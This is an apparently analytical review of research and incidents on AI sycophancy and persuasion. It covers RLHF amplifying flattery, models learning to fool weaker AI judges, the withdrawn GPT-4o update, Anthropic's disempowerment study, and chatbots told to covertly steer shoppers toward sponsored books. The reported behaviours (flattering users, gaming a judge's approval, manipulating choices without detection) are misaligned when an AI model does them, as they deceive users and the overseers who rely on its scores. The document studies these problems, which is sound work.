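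### How a small bias grows

The general mechanism doesn't depend on these experiments. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on approval makes a model agree more often with users' mistakes. In the idealised version of this training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that a user states a false belief and the model agrees 30% of the time. If agreeing answers score one point more than corrections, agreement rises to 54% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 2. If corrections score one point more, it falls to 14% and then to 5%. (These numbers are invented.) More training makes the model more sycophantic or more truthful depending on which kind of answer the scores favour.

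Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available scoring models rate agreement above correction when a user has suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they generated more responses and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. So on most questions, selecting more strongly for approval made the answers more truthful. Overall, though, a model that had gone through the full training agreed with users' mistakes more often than the model it started from.

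The formula also gives the optimists a reason to think more capable models might become less sycophantic in training than weaker ones, since they answer correctly more often to begin with. If a model initially agrees with a false belief only 1% of the time, training raises that rate to just under 3% when β is 1, because it multiplies a small number. However, Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models tended to be more sycophantic.

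They conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. Chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, which paid annotators usually do not.

### AI judges and AI critics

Developers can also have another AI do the judging, which makes the effect cheaper to study. In one experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model graded its own answers to school mathematics problems and learned from those grades. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the inflation in the pass rate disappeared and accuracy rose by three points. This matches Wen and colleagues' accurate-reward result, without the problem of missing text.

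In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge. The judge's approval kept rising after the model's accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. A still weaker judge was easier to fool, and the trained model exploited it sooner.

They then added a critic, which argued against each solution and was rewarded more when the judge rejected it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers gave 77.3% accuracy. A buyer would get roughly this kind of critic by paying for a rival's AI to find fault with the first vendor's work.

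But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which they admit left it less room to explain its objections. In the political experiments, the amount of material also seemed to persuade people, so a buyer who hires an AI auditor may want to give it a word limit.

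### How much flattery people reward

Developers set the reward in these training experiments, but what they would learn from paying customers depends on what those customers like. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a Duke University study, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy before agreement, two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. All four scored 53 to 54% on a general knowledge test, but they differed greatly on another set of questions, in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer.

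| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective version | Improvement in users' writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. The objective version received the lowest satisfaction ratings by a clear margin. It also scored lower on trust than the unprompted version, although it was the one that kept its correct answers.

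However, the strongly sycophantic model lost another 51 points of accuracy compared with the unprompted model, and its satisfaction ratings were no higher. If ratings level off like this, a developer who trains for them has no reason to keep making a model more flattering. That counts against the idea that sellers can keep raising buyers' verdicts indefinitely.

This evidence is limited because each version had only about 50 raters, and the unprompted model already averaged 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Flattery is also a crude technique, and people may tire of praise but still be impressed by invented statistics.

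The study also doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The participants were discussing opinions and didn't see the accuracy test, and the objective version may have lost points for its tone. In a second experiment, 198 other people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5. Scores improved slightly throughout, with no detectable difference in final quality between versions. The more agreeable assistant apparently did no harm, though Naveed and Fain note that the emails may have been too easy to reveal any.

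People choose agreeable assistants as well as rating them more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

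Those people may not have been fooled, since someone who wants sympathy and gets it has what they wanted. A longer experiment by the same team is more worrying. For three weeks, participants discussed situations in which they had done, or were considering, something possibly unwise, such as neglecting their sleep. Those with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. This advantage lasted through twelve sessions. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people had grown warier of Claude within ten questions, but quiz questions have right answers, which personal advice often lacks.

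The neutral version was probably drier than anything on the market, because a second step removed all validating language from its replies. Participants could not choose an ordinary assistant. Like the Duke study, this one shows that people prefer an agreeable assistant to a detached one, but not that they want more flattery than ordinary products provide.

### Varying the gap

None of the experiments with human judges varied the capability gap between model and judge. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, and they list not testing weaker and stronger evaluators as one of their limitations. The other two teams changed only a single model's instructions. These experiments are evidence of how much AI systems sway judges, but that influence could still rise or fall as the systems become more capable.

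*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did vary the gap, using AI judges. Wang trained two small models, one three times the size of the other, to win the approval of various judges on school mathematics. The table shows the rise in the share of wrong answers each judge accepted, as a percentage of the largest possible rise.

| Judge | Smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) | Larger model (1.5 billion) |
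|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.4% | 41.4% |

Better judges were much harder to fool, but the larger model was no better than the smaller one at fooling the same judge. (The difference in the last row disappears after a correction for answers that the grading software misread.) Wang concludes that how much a judge is fooled depends on the judge's own ability, though twelve pairings of model and judge were too few to rule out an effect of the gap in ability between them. Google DeepMind's experiment with a weaker judge can't separate the two explanations either, because weakening a judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap.

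If people are like Wang's judges, a more capable AI won't be better at misleading the same buyer about the same work. That would support the optimists, with two qualifications. Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as capable as the models they judged, whereas the worry is about buyers who are less capable than the AI. Buyers also give AI harder tasks as it improves, and they are less able to judge the results.

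A human version of Wang's experiment could use three generations of a model and three groups of judges, such as people who have never programmed, students and professional programmers. Each model would write programs for the same problems, both before and after training on approval, and report how well each program works. The researchers would keep a full set of hidden tests and compare the results from before and after training to see how much the training adds.

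The main difficulty is that a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot even without any persuasion. Some of the judges should therefore see the same programs in a standard layout, without the report. The persuasion effect is how much more often judges accept a faulty program when they see the report. If the report raises that rate by 5 percentage points for the oldest model and 15 for the newest, with judges of the same skill, buyers are becoming easier to sway. The three comparisons by Wen and colleagues took 150 hours of human evaluation. At that rate, nine pairings of model and judges, each with and without the report, would take about 900 hours, and any company that sells these models could afford to pay for them.

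## User ratings in deployed chatbots and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o partly on its customers' approval ratings. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within a week. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, so the update tested training on approval at a far larger scale than any laboratory experiment. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

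### What went into the update

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each update, its engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them. In the last stage of training, several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weights on these signals determine which answers the model learns to give. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of each user.

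Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower than a candid one on the main signal and 0.6 points higher on the thumbs signal. If engineers only add the thumbs signal at half weight, the flattering answer still scores 0.1 lower overall (−0.4 + 0.3). If they only cut the main signal's weight to 0.7, it scores 0.28 lower. Testing each change separately would therefore not reveal a problem, but with both changes the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher and training starts to favour flattery.

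OpenAI had reason to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It made the update by changing the training of an existing model, not by building a much more capable one. The episode is therefore evidence of how much training for users' approval can reduce a product's quality, but it provides little evidence about whether that effect grows with capability.

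### What the tests found

Before a release, OpenAI runs fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The April version generally did well on them. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked it. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do, and weren't designed to detect a model flattering a well-meaning user, for example by calling his business plan brilliant.

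OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. A New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that this version stood out among a handful of candidates. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

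The only warning came from the staff who chat with each new model to judge its behaviour. OpenAI wrote that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If so, OpenAI overruled staff who had already identified the problem. On either account, the company chose to rely on favourable numbers over a few experts' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

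### Four days to a withdrawal

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". A complaint like this is easy to pass on because any reader can see what is wrong. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

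The withdrawal is an excellent example for optimists. Customers complained publicly, and OpenAI gave up an update that had done well on the company's own measures. The case also fits Barnett and colleagues' argument about releasing models and patching them. Most users didn't have to object. The people in the A/B test had liked the new version, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's "most vocal users". A minority who notice a problem can protect the rest, provided that the seller cares about being embarrassed.

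Pessimists can point out that the worse product had scored higher on the measurements OpenAI used to choose between them. The minority could correct this only because the flattery was so crude. People needed no expertise to see through praise for a soggy cereal cafe, and the change was so sudden that they could compare ChatGPT with how it had behaved earlier that week. If OpenAI had made the same change through ten small updates, each might have won its A/B test and stayed.

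After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI restored a version from late March, which it described as having "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. OpenAI kept the March version because an older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. The complaints therefore led OpenAI to undo only the most recent increase in flattery. In the terms of the earlier worked example, better checkable quality helped keep a product with a larger persuasion effect on the market.

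### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is the judgment of OpenAI's staff. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates together with their known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change should help detect flattery that people tire of but won't detect a false impression that lasts, a point Christiano made when Ngo brought up long-term customer retention.

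Complaints may also have improved OpenAI's explanation of the update. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user wrote that the company's first post sidestepped the "absurd, unearned praise" and that a tweet was not enough to tell people how the model had changed. The software blogger Willison (2025) had called the same post "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the longer one that followed, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

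The fixes seem to have reduced obvious flattery. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training GPT-5, which was released that August. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit flattery, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users. The A/B figures are the better evidence because they come from real conversations. But OpenAI defined sycophancy for both the training and the measurement, and the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the scoring detects. Still, a more capable model flattered people less by this measure, which is evidence against a simple link between capability and sycophancy.

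OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers a further update in October, which the company made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. The company also introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

These results don't show whether OpenAI would now hold back a version that its users preferred, and by the autumn it was under pressure to release one. Some customers complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as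 "candid" or "friendly".

In April customers complained about too much flattery, and a few months later about too little warmth. Public complaints push a company towards what its customers like, which may or may not be what serves them. Warmth and accuracy can go together, though, and people objected to more than the tone. In a forum comment on the launch, Newgas agreed that OpenAI had reduced sycophancy and received many complaints for it, but blamed much of the trouble on tighter usage limits and worse models.

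### What people approve of in conversations with Claude

In the GPT-4o case, people could see that something was wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for influence that users might not notice or might even welcome. Anthropic researchers carried out the study with two outside academics. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025.

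It counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. These are seldom directly visible in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. For example, a user having relationship problems might ask Claude whether their partner is manipulative. Claude would risk distorting the user's beliefs if it confirmed this without question, their values if it told them what to prioritise, and their actions if it wrote a confrontational message that they sent unchanged.

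A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard, since "moderate" counts as a match when the human chose "severe".

Claude users can send a conversation to Anthropic as feedback by giving it a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on 563,612 of these rated conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. Of these, 79.8% had a thumbs up, which is the baseline for the other approval rates in the table. The frequencies of severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the December sample.

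| Potential distortion | Severe cases in December sample | Approval when potential was moderate or severe | Approval when it seemed to have taken effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Well below |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above baseline | Well below |

Severe cases of each kind were rarer than one in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development. Even at the rate found for severe cases involving beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily.

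Sharma and colleagues found higher approval within each subject, so it isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than code. The increase can be at most about 20 percentage points, because the baseline is already 79.8%.

It is less clear whether the users were wrong to approve. In one of the paper's examples, from a related experiment, an invented user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the AI to "just decide for me". In one answer, the AI told the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The researchers' grader classed this answer as disempowering, but passed another that gave much the same advice and left the decision to the user. Many people in that position would prefer the first answer, and they wouldn't be wrong to.

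Sharma and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses. They then selected answers using a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The scoring model was roughly neutral, whereas raw thumbs-up data would have favoured more disempowering answers. OpenAI's main reward signal seems to have kept a similar bias in check until the April update diluted it. A developer can collect biased approval ratings without training much of the bias into its models, provided it limits how much the ratings count.

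### Only the people who click

All the approval figures for Claude come from users who chose to press a rating button. Anthropic warns that these users may not be typical, and that people are more likely to rate conversations that were notably good or bad.

Differences in how often pleased and uneasy people leave ratings could create the whole pattern. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people have a flattering conversation, and half are pleased and half are uneasy. If 5% of the pleased and 1% of the uneasy click a rating button, Anthropic receives 25 thumbs up and 5 thumbs down. Approval is 83%, above the baseline, although half the people were uneasy. If uneasy people are more likely to click than pleased ones, the ratings instead understate how much people liked the conversation.

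OpenAI's A/B test is stronger evidence on this point because users also returned more often to the sycophantic version, and return visits don't depend on anyone pressing a rating button. However, someone who comes back every day hasn't necessarily judged the answers to be good.

Users may also rate a response before they come to regret acting on it. The low approval for distorted actions comes largely from users who said they regretted something, such as sending a former partner a message that Claude had written. But the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. If someone sends the message, loses a friend and never reopens the chat, the data contain no sign of regret, and perhaps a thumbs up given when the message looked perfect.

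### The rise during 2025

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. This timing does not by itself show that more capable models have more power over their users.

Sharma and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. The increase was gradual, over several months, but a change in the model alone should have caused a jump at release. More of the rated conversations were also about personal matters, and more of the people in them seemed vulnerable. The rate rose within the riskiest subjects too, so a change of subject can't fully explain the increase. But people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it.

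Another possibility they raise is that better models make fewer plain mistakes, so people send fewer complaints about mistakes and everything else becomes a larger share of the ratings. Their monthly approval figures allow a rough check. Approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If that happened only because complaints about errors disappeared, every 100 ratings would have become about 90, and the same number of potentially disempowering conversations would make up a share about 11% larger (5.5% instead of 5%, for example). From May to July 2025, around the time of the sharp increase, approval rose only from 81.5% to 83.7%, which by the same calculation would make the share less than 3% larger. A drop in complaints about errors therefore probably explains little of the increase, unless people also stopped bothering to praise routine work.

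Evidence conflicts on whether the models themselves have become more flattering. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next. However, Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (2026), a Russian press report, describes a Stanford study that gave twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 the prompts from earlier research. Nearly half of 50 well-known quirks had practically vanished, but three, including sycophancy, had grown stronger. Repeating the same prompts is a better test of a trend than user ratings, which can also shift because the users change. Both findings may be right, since Anthropic was reporting its own measurements of its own models.

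The Stanford result is the best evidence here for the pessimists, but it concerns how models behave rather than how buyers judge them. If people have learned to discount flattery, a more sycophantic model might sway them no more than its predecessor did.

### What people can complain about

Users who already know the right answer, like the one who asked about the soggy cereal cafe, can complain about a wrong one. People can also complain when advice fails in front of somebody else, as when a message that Claude wrote annoys its recipient. This may be why conversations about regretted actions had low ratings.

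A false belief can last much longer without anything contradicting it. When users seemed to have adopted one and acted on it, most expressed continued belief, and their ratings stayed above the baseline. Such users may even write in to praise the chatbot. In March 2025, a month before the withdrawn update, Altman and other OpenAI executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs of trouble.

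The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. It is hard to know how far the chatbot caused these crises. In at least one case, the complaint came from the user's family. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, filed a lawsuit in August, four months after his death. OpenAI had withdrawn the embarrassing GPT-4o update in four days, but the more serious problem of users' mental health crises took months to become public.

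Greater capability might make complaints rarer still. A weak model that flatters users praises a bad business plan in terms that would fit any plan. A more capable one could praise only the plan's real strengths, and the customer would need to know something about the business to object. Neither the GPT-4o case nor the Claude study tests this, but students in the programming experiment similarly found fewer of the obvious mistakes after the model had trained on approval.

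More capable models also help people find the problem. Anthropic used its own models to analyze 1.5 million conversations, more than any human team could have read, and found patterns that users hadn't reported and often liked. A seller that wants to know about such patterns can look for them without waiting for complaints. The vendor of the complaints assistant could already run a similar check by comparing each monthly summary with the letters it describes, but it has no commercial reason to start because its customers haven't complained about the summaries.

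## An AI shopping assistant that promotes sponsored books

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ads were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). A company that sells advertising in its chatbot has an interest in what its users buy, as well as in whether they like its answers. Also in January, researchers at Princeton began an experiment on whether shoppers notice when an AI assistant steers them towards a sponsor's product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that most shoppers do not notice.

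### How the shop worked

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and promised each of them a book of their choice. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, from lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s on Goodreads, a book-rating site. Whenever someone searched or asked for a recommendation, the software found the best matches and randomly made one in five of them "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, and people who paid no attention to the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

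About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was a search page that put sponsored books at the top of ordinary results. The other four had a chatbot that showed five books at a time. The neutral chatbot put the sponsored book first but kept the catalogue's descriptions. The persuasive chatbot wrote its own descriptions and had instructions to steer people strongly towards the sponsored book. The labelled chatbot did the same, but people got a warning that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on them. The concealing chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice. The software randomly assigned each chatbot user to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek v3.2.

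| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral assistant | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive assistant | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled assistant | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealing assistant | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the chatbot to persuade them caused a very large increase. With the persuasive assistant, the one sponsored book in each set of five got 61.2% of the choices, while the other four averaged 9.7% each. A sponsored book was about six times as likely to be chosen as an unsponsored one of the same average quality, compared with 1.15 times on the search page. A bestseller list from a shop using this assistant would mostly reflect which books were sponsored,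 whether or not any reader was worse off.

The persuasive assistant praised sponsored books, used 67 more words on average to describe them, and criticized the other books. The tactics most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them without enthusiasm. These tactics may not have caused the choices, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation. Outright false claims were rare, so checking the assistant's facts would not have protected people much.

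### Who noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought the shop had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of these picks that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Someone who picked two books, only one of them sponsored, would score 50%.

With the persuasive assistant, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored. Multiplying the two figures gives the 17.9% in the table. The score is low because most people noticed no bias, though those who did usually knew which book the assistant was promoting.

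Some people report bias almost regardless of what they see. Among people who used the search page, 11.7% reported bias, but they identified the sponsored books little better than chance. Compared with that baseline, the persuasive assistant raised the share who reported bias by only about 11 percentage points, although it changed the choices of more than a third of its users. The share who reported bias with the concealing assistant did not differ significantly from the share on the search page.

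The 35.1% figure for the labelled assistant probably understates how many people knew which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues conclude that nearly two in three people failed to identify the promoted products despite the labels. But people were asked to name the favoured books only if they had reported bias, and about 60% had not. Some of them may have seen the label and thought that an openly sponsored recommendation wasn't biased, or that the book suited them anyway.

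### Labels, explanations and tables

People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often with labels than without them, but the difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may have helped somewhat. But more than half of the people who had both a warning and a label still chose a sponsored book.

People do take labels into account in other ways. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), human judges compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They preferred the ad closer to the end of the answer when it was labelled than when it wasn't. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites an experiment by Farmer and Harding in which signs of a profit motive reduced what people would pay for products recommended by AI, relative to human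 recommendations.

A "Sponsored" label shows that someone has paid, but not that the assistant has described the other four books less favourably. Salvi and colleagues suspect that this is why their labels had so little effect. Research on financial products suggests that the form of a disclosure matters. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) recounts that making index fund fees easier to find did not always lead investors to the cheapest fund, whereas payday borrowers did change their behaviour after seeing their accumulated fees in a clearer form.

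Explaining the influence as it happens seems to work much better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out manipulative wording, explained the tactic and named the incentive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no explanations. The study tested advice rather than shopping, and people have more reason to resist harmful advice than a recommendation for a decent novel. Still, it suggests that the book buyers' problem was partly that nobody had shown them how the assistant was steering them.

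Shoppers may also be able to protect themselves without noticing the promotion. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short requests that a user could add when a company had mildly instructed its assistant to promote sponsored products. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A shopper could ask for a comparison table every time. However, the persuasive assistant had much stronger instructions, so these requests might have worked less well on it.

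### Harmed, or moved between books they liked equally

Salvi and colleagues tried to measure whether people valued the books they had chosen. Each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and let everyone decide again.

| Version | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% |
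| Neutral assistant | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive assistant | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled assistant | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealing assistant | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The versions show no statistically significant differences in the first decision. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had just gone along with the assistant should have been quick to take the money. But a persuasive description could also make someone overvalue a book, and the first decision doesn't show whether that happened or the book was a good match.

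The second decision is more informative, and it suggests that little harm occurred. Once people knew about the sponsorship, those who had used the persuasive assistant kept their books about as often as those who had used the search page. If the assistant had talked many of its users out of books they liked much better, more of them should have taken the dollar. But they hadn't read the books yet, and may still have believed what the assistant had told them.

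Most people had taken the dollar to begin with, so the fall of about five points is a larger share of those who had kept their book. With the persuasive assistant, 26 of these roughly 152 people, or about one in six, now gave it up, compared with 10 of 133 on the search page. Some may have done so because they resented the deception rather than because they thought less of the book. The share who kept their book also fell by 3.2 points with the neutral assistant, which had not talked up any book.

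The measure also misses some losses. A reader who would pay 80 cents for her favourite and 40 cents for the sponsored book takes the dollar either way, so her loss doesn't appear in the data. But her loss can't have been large. In a pilot, almost everyone preferred $2 to their book, which suggests that few participants valued any book on offer at more than $2.

Buyers in this shop risked little harm because every title came from a list of favourites, the software had already matched it to the request, and nobody paid the price on the page. A real sponsor might be selling something overpriced or unsuitable. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would recommend a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as an otherwise equal one. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. If shoppers followed such advice as readily as the book buyers did, they would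 lose money.

ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition and markets, describes an experiment in which people who used conversational AI for shopping advice tended to spend more, even when they didn't get better products.

In a September 2026 follow-up, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li gave simulated shoppers fixed preferences, so that the best product for each was known in advance. When the assistant asked a one-sided question that favoured the sponsor, sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%. The shoppers lost nothing in the 16 cases where the sponsored product was already best for them. In the other 24, their average loss was 0.09 on a scale where not buying at all was worth 0.24. A mild commercial instruction changed no choices. The simulation can't show how people would behave, but it measured how much each shopper would have liked the alternatives,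 which the book experiment did not.

Buyers in a real shop would also get to read their books, and someone who kept getting dull recommendations might stop trusting the assistant. Optimists expect this kind of correction. It couldn't happen in the experiment, which covered a single purchase. Because of logistical problems, the researchers also paid out the retail price in cash instead of providing the books, so they couldn't ask later whether people had enjoyed their choices. Even in a real shop, though, readers learn only about the books they read, so someone who enjoys a sponsored novel won't discover that she would have enjoyed another one more.

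### Comparing the models

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models in any version of the shop. They suggest that commercial persuasiveness is a general property of current frontier models. That may be right, but only about 80 people used each model in each version, so the share who chose a sponsored book has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for each model. When the assistant was persuasive, that share was 47.6% with GPT-5.2 and 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. A 20-point difference would matter a great deal to an advertiser, but with so many comparisons it could be due to chance.

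The ranking also changed between versions of the experiment. GPT-5.2 came last in the persuasive version but was almost level with the leader in the labelled one. Qwen3 235b, an open model and the weakest of the five on most benchmarks, was in the top three in all three persuasion versions. This is weak evidence against a close link between general capability and skill at selling. It would be stronger if the experiment had included a much less capable model. Perhaps any model that can write a fluent, personal recommendation sells about equally well, and an older model that couldn't would have failed. The experiment can't show whether future models will do better.

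*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) offers a rough comparison from an earlier experiment. GPT-4 subtly steered people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 36% of them would have chosen differently if GPT-4 had steered them towards the other product. If the steering worked equally well in both directions, GPT-4 changed the choices of about 36% of those who would otherwise have picked the product it wasn't promoting.

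The same calculation for the books, with the neutral assistant as the baseline, gives 47% for the persuasive assistant but only 19% for the concealing one, whose instructions were closer to GPT-4's. The apparent trend therefore depends on which version is used for the comparison. Far fewer people noticed the steering in the newer experiment than in the GPT-4 one, where 61% did, but two products are easier to compare than five, and the surveys asked different questions. Noticing didn't help people much in 2024 either, as the steering still had a significant, though smaller, effect on those who detected it.

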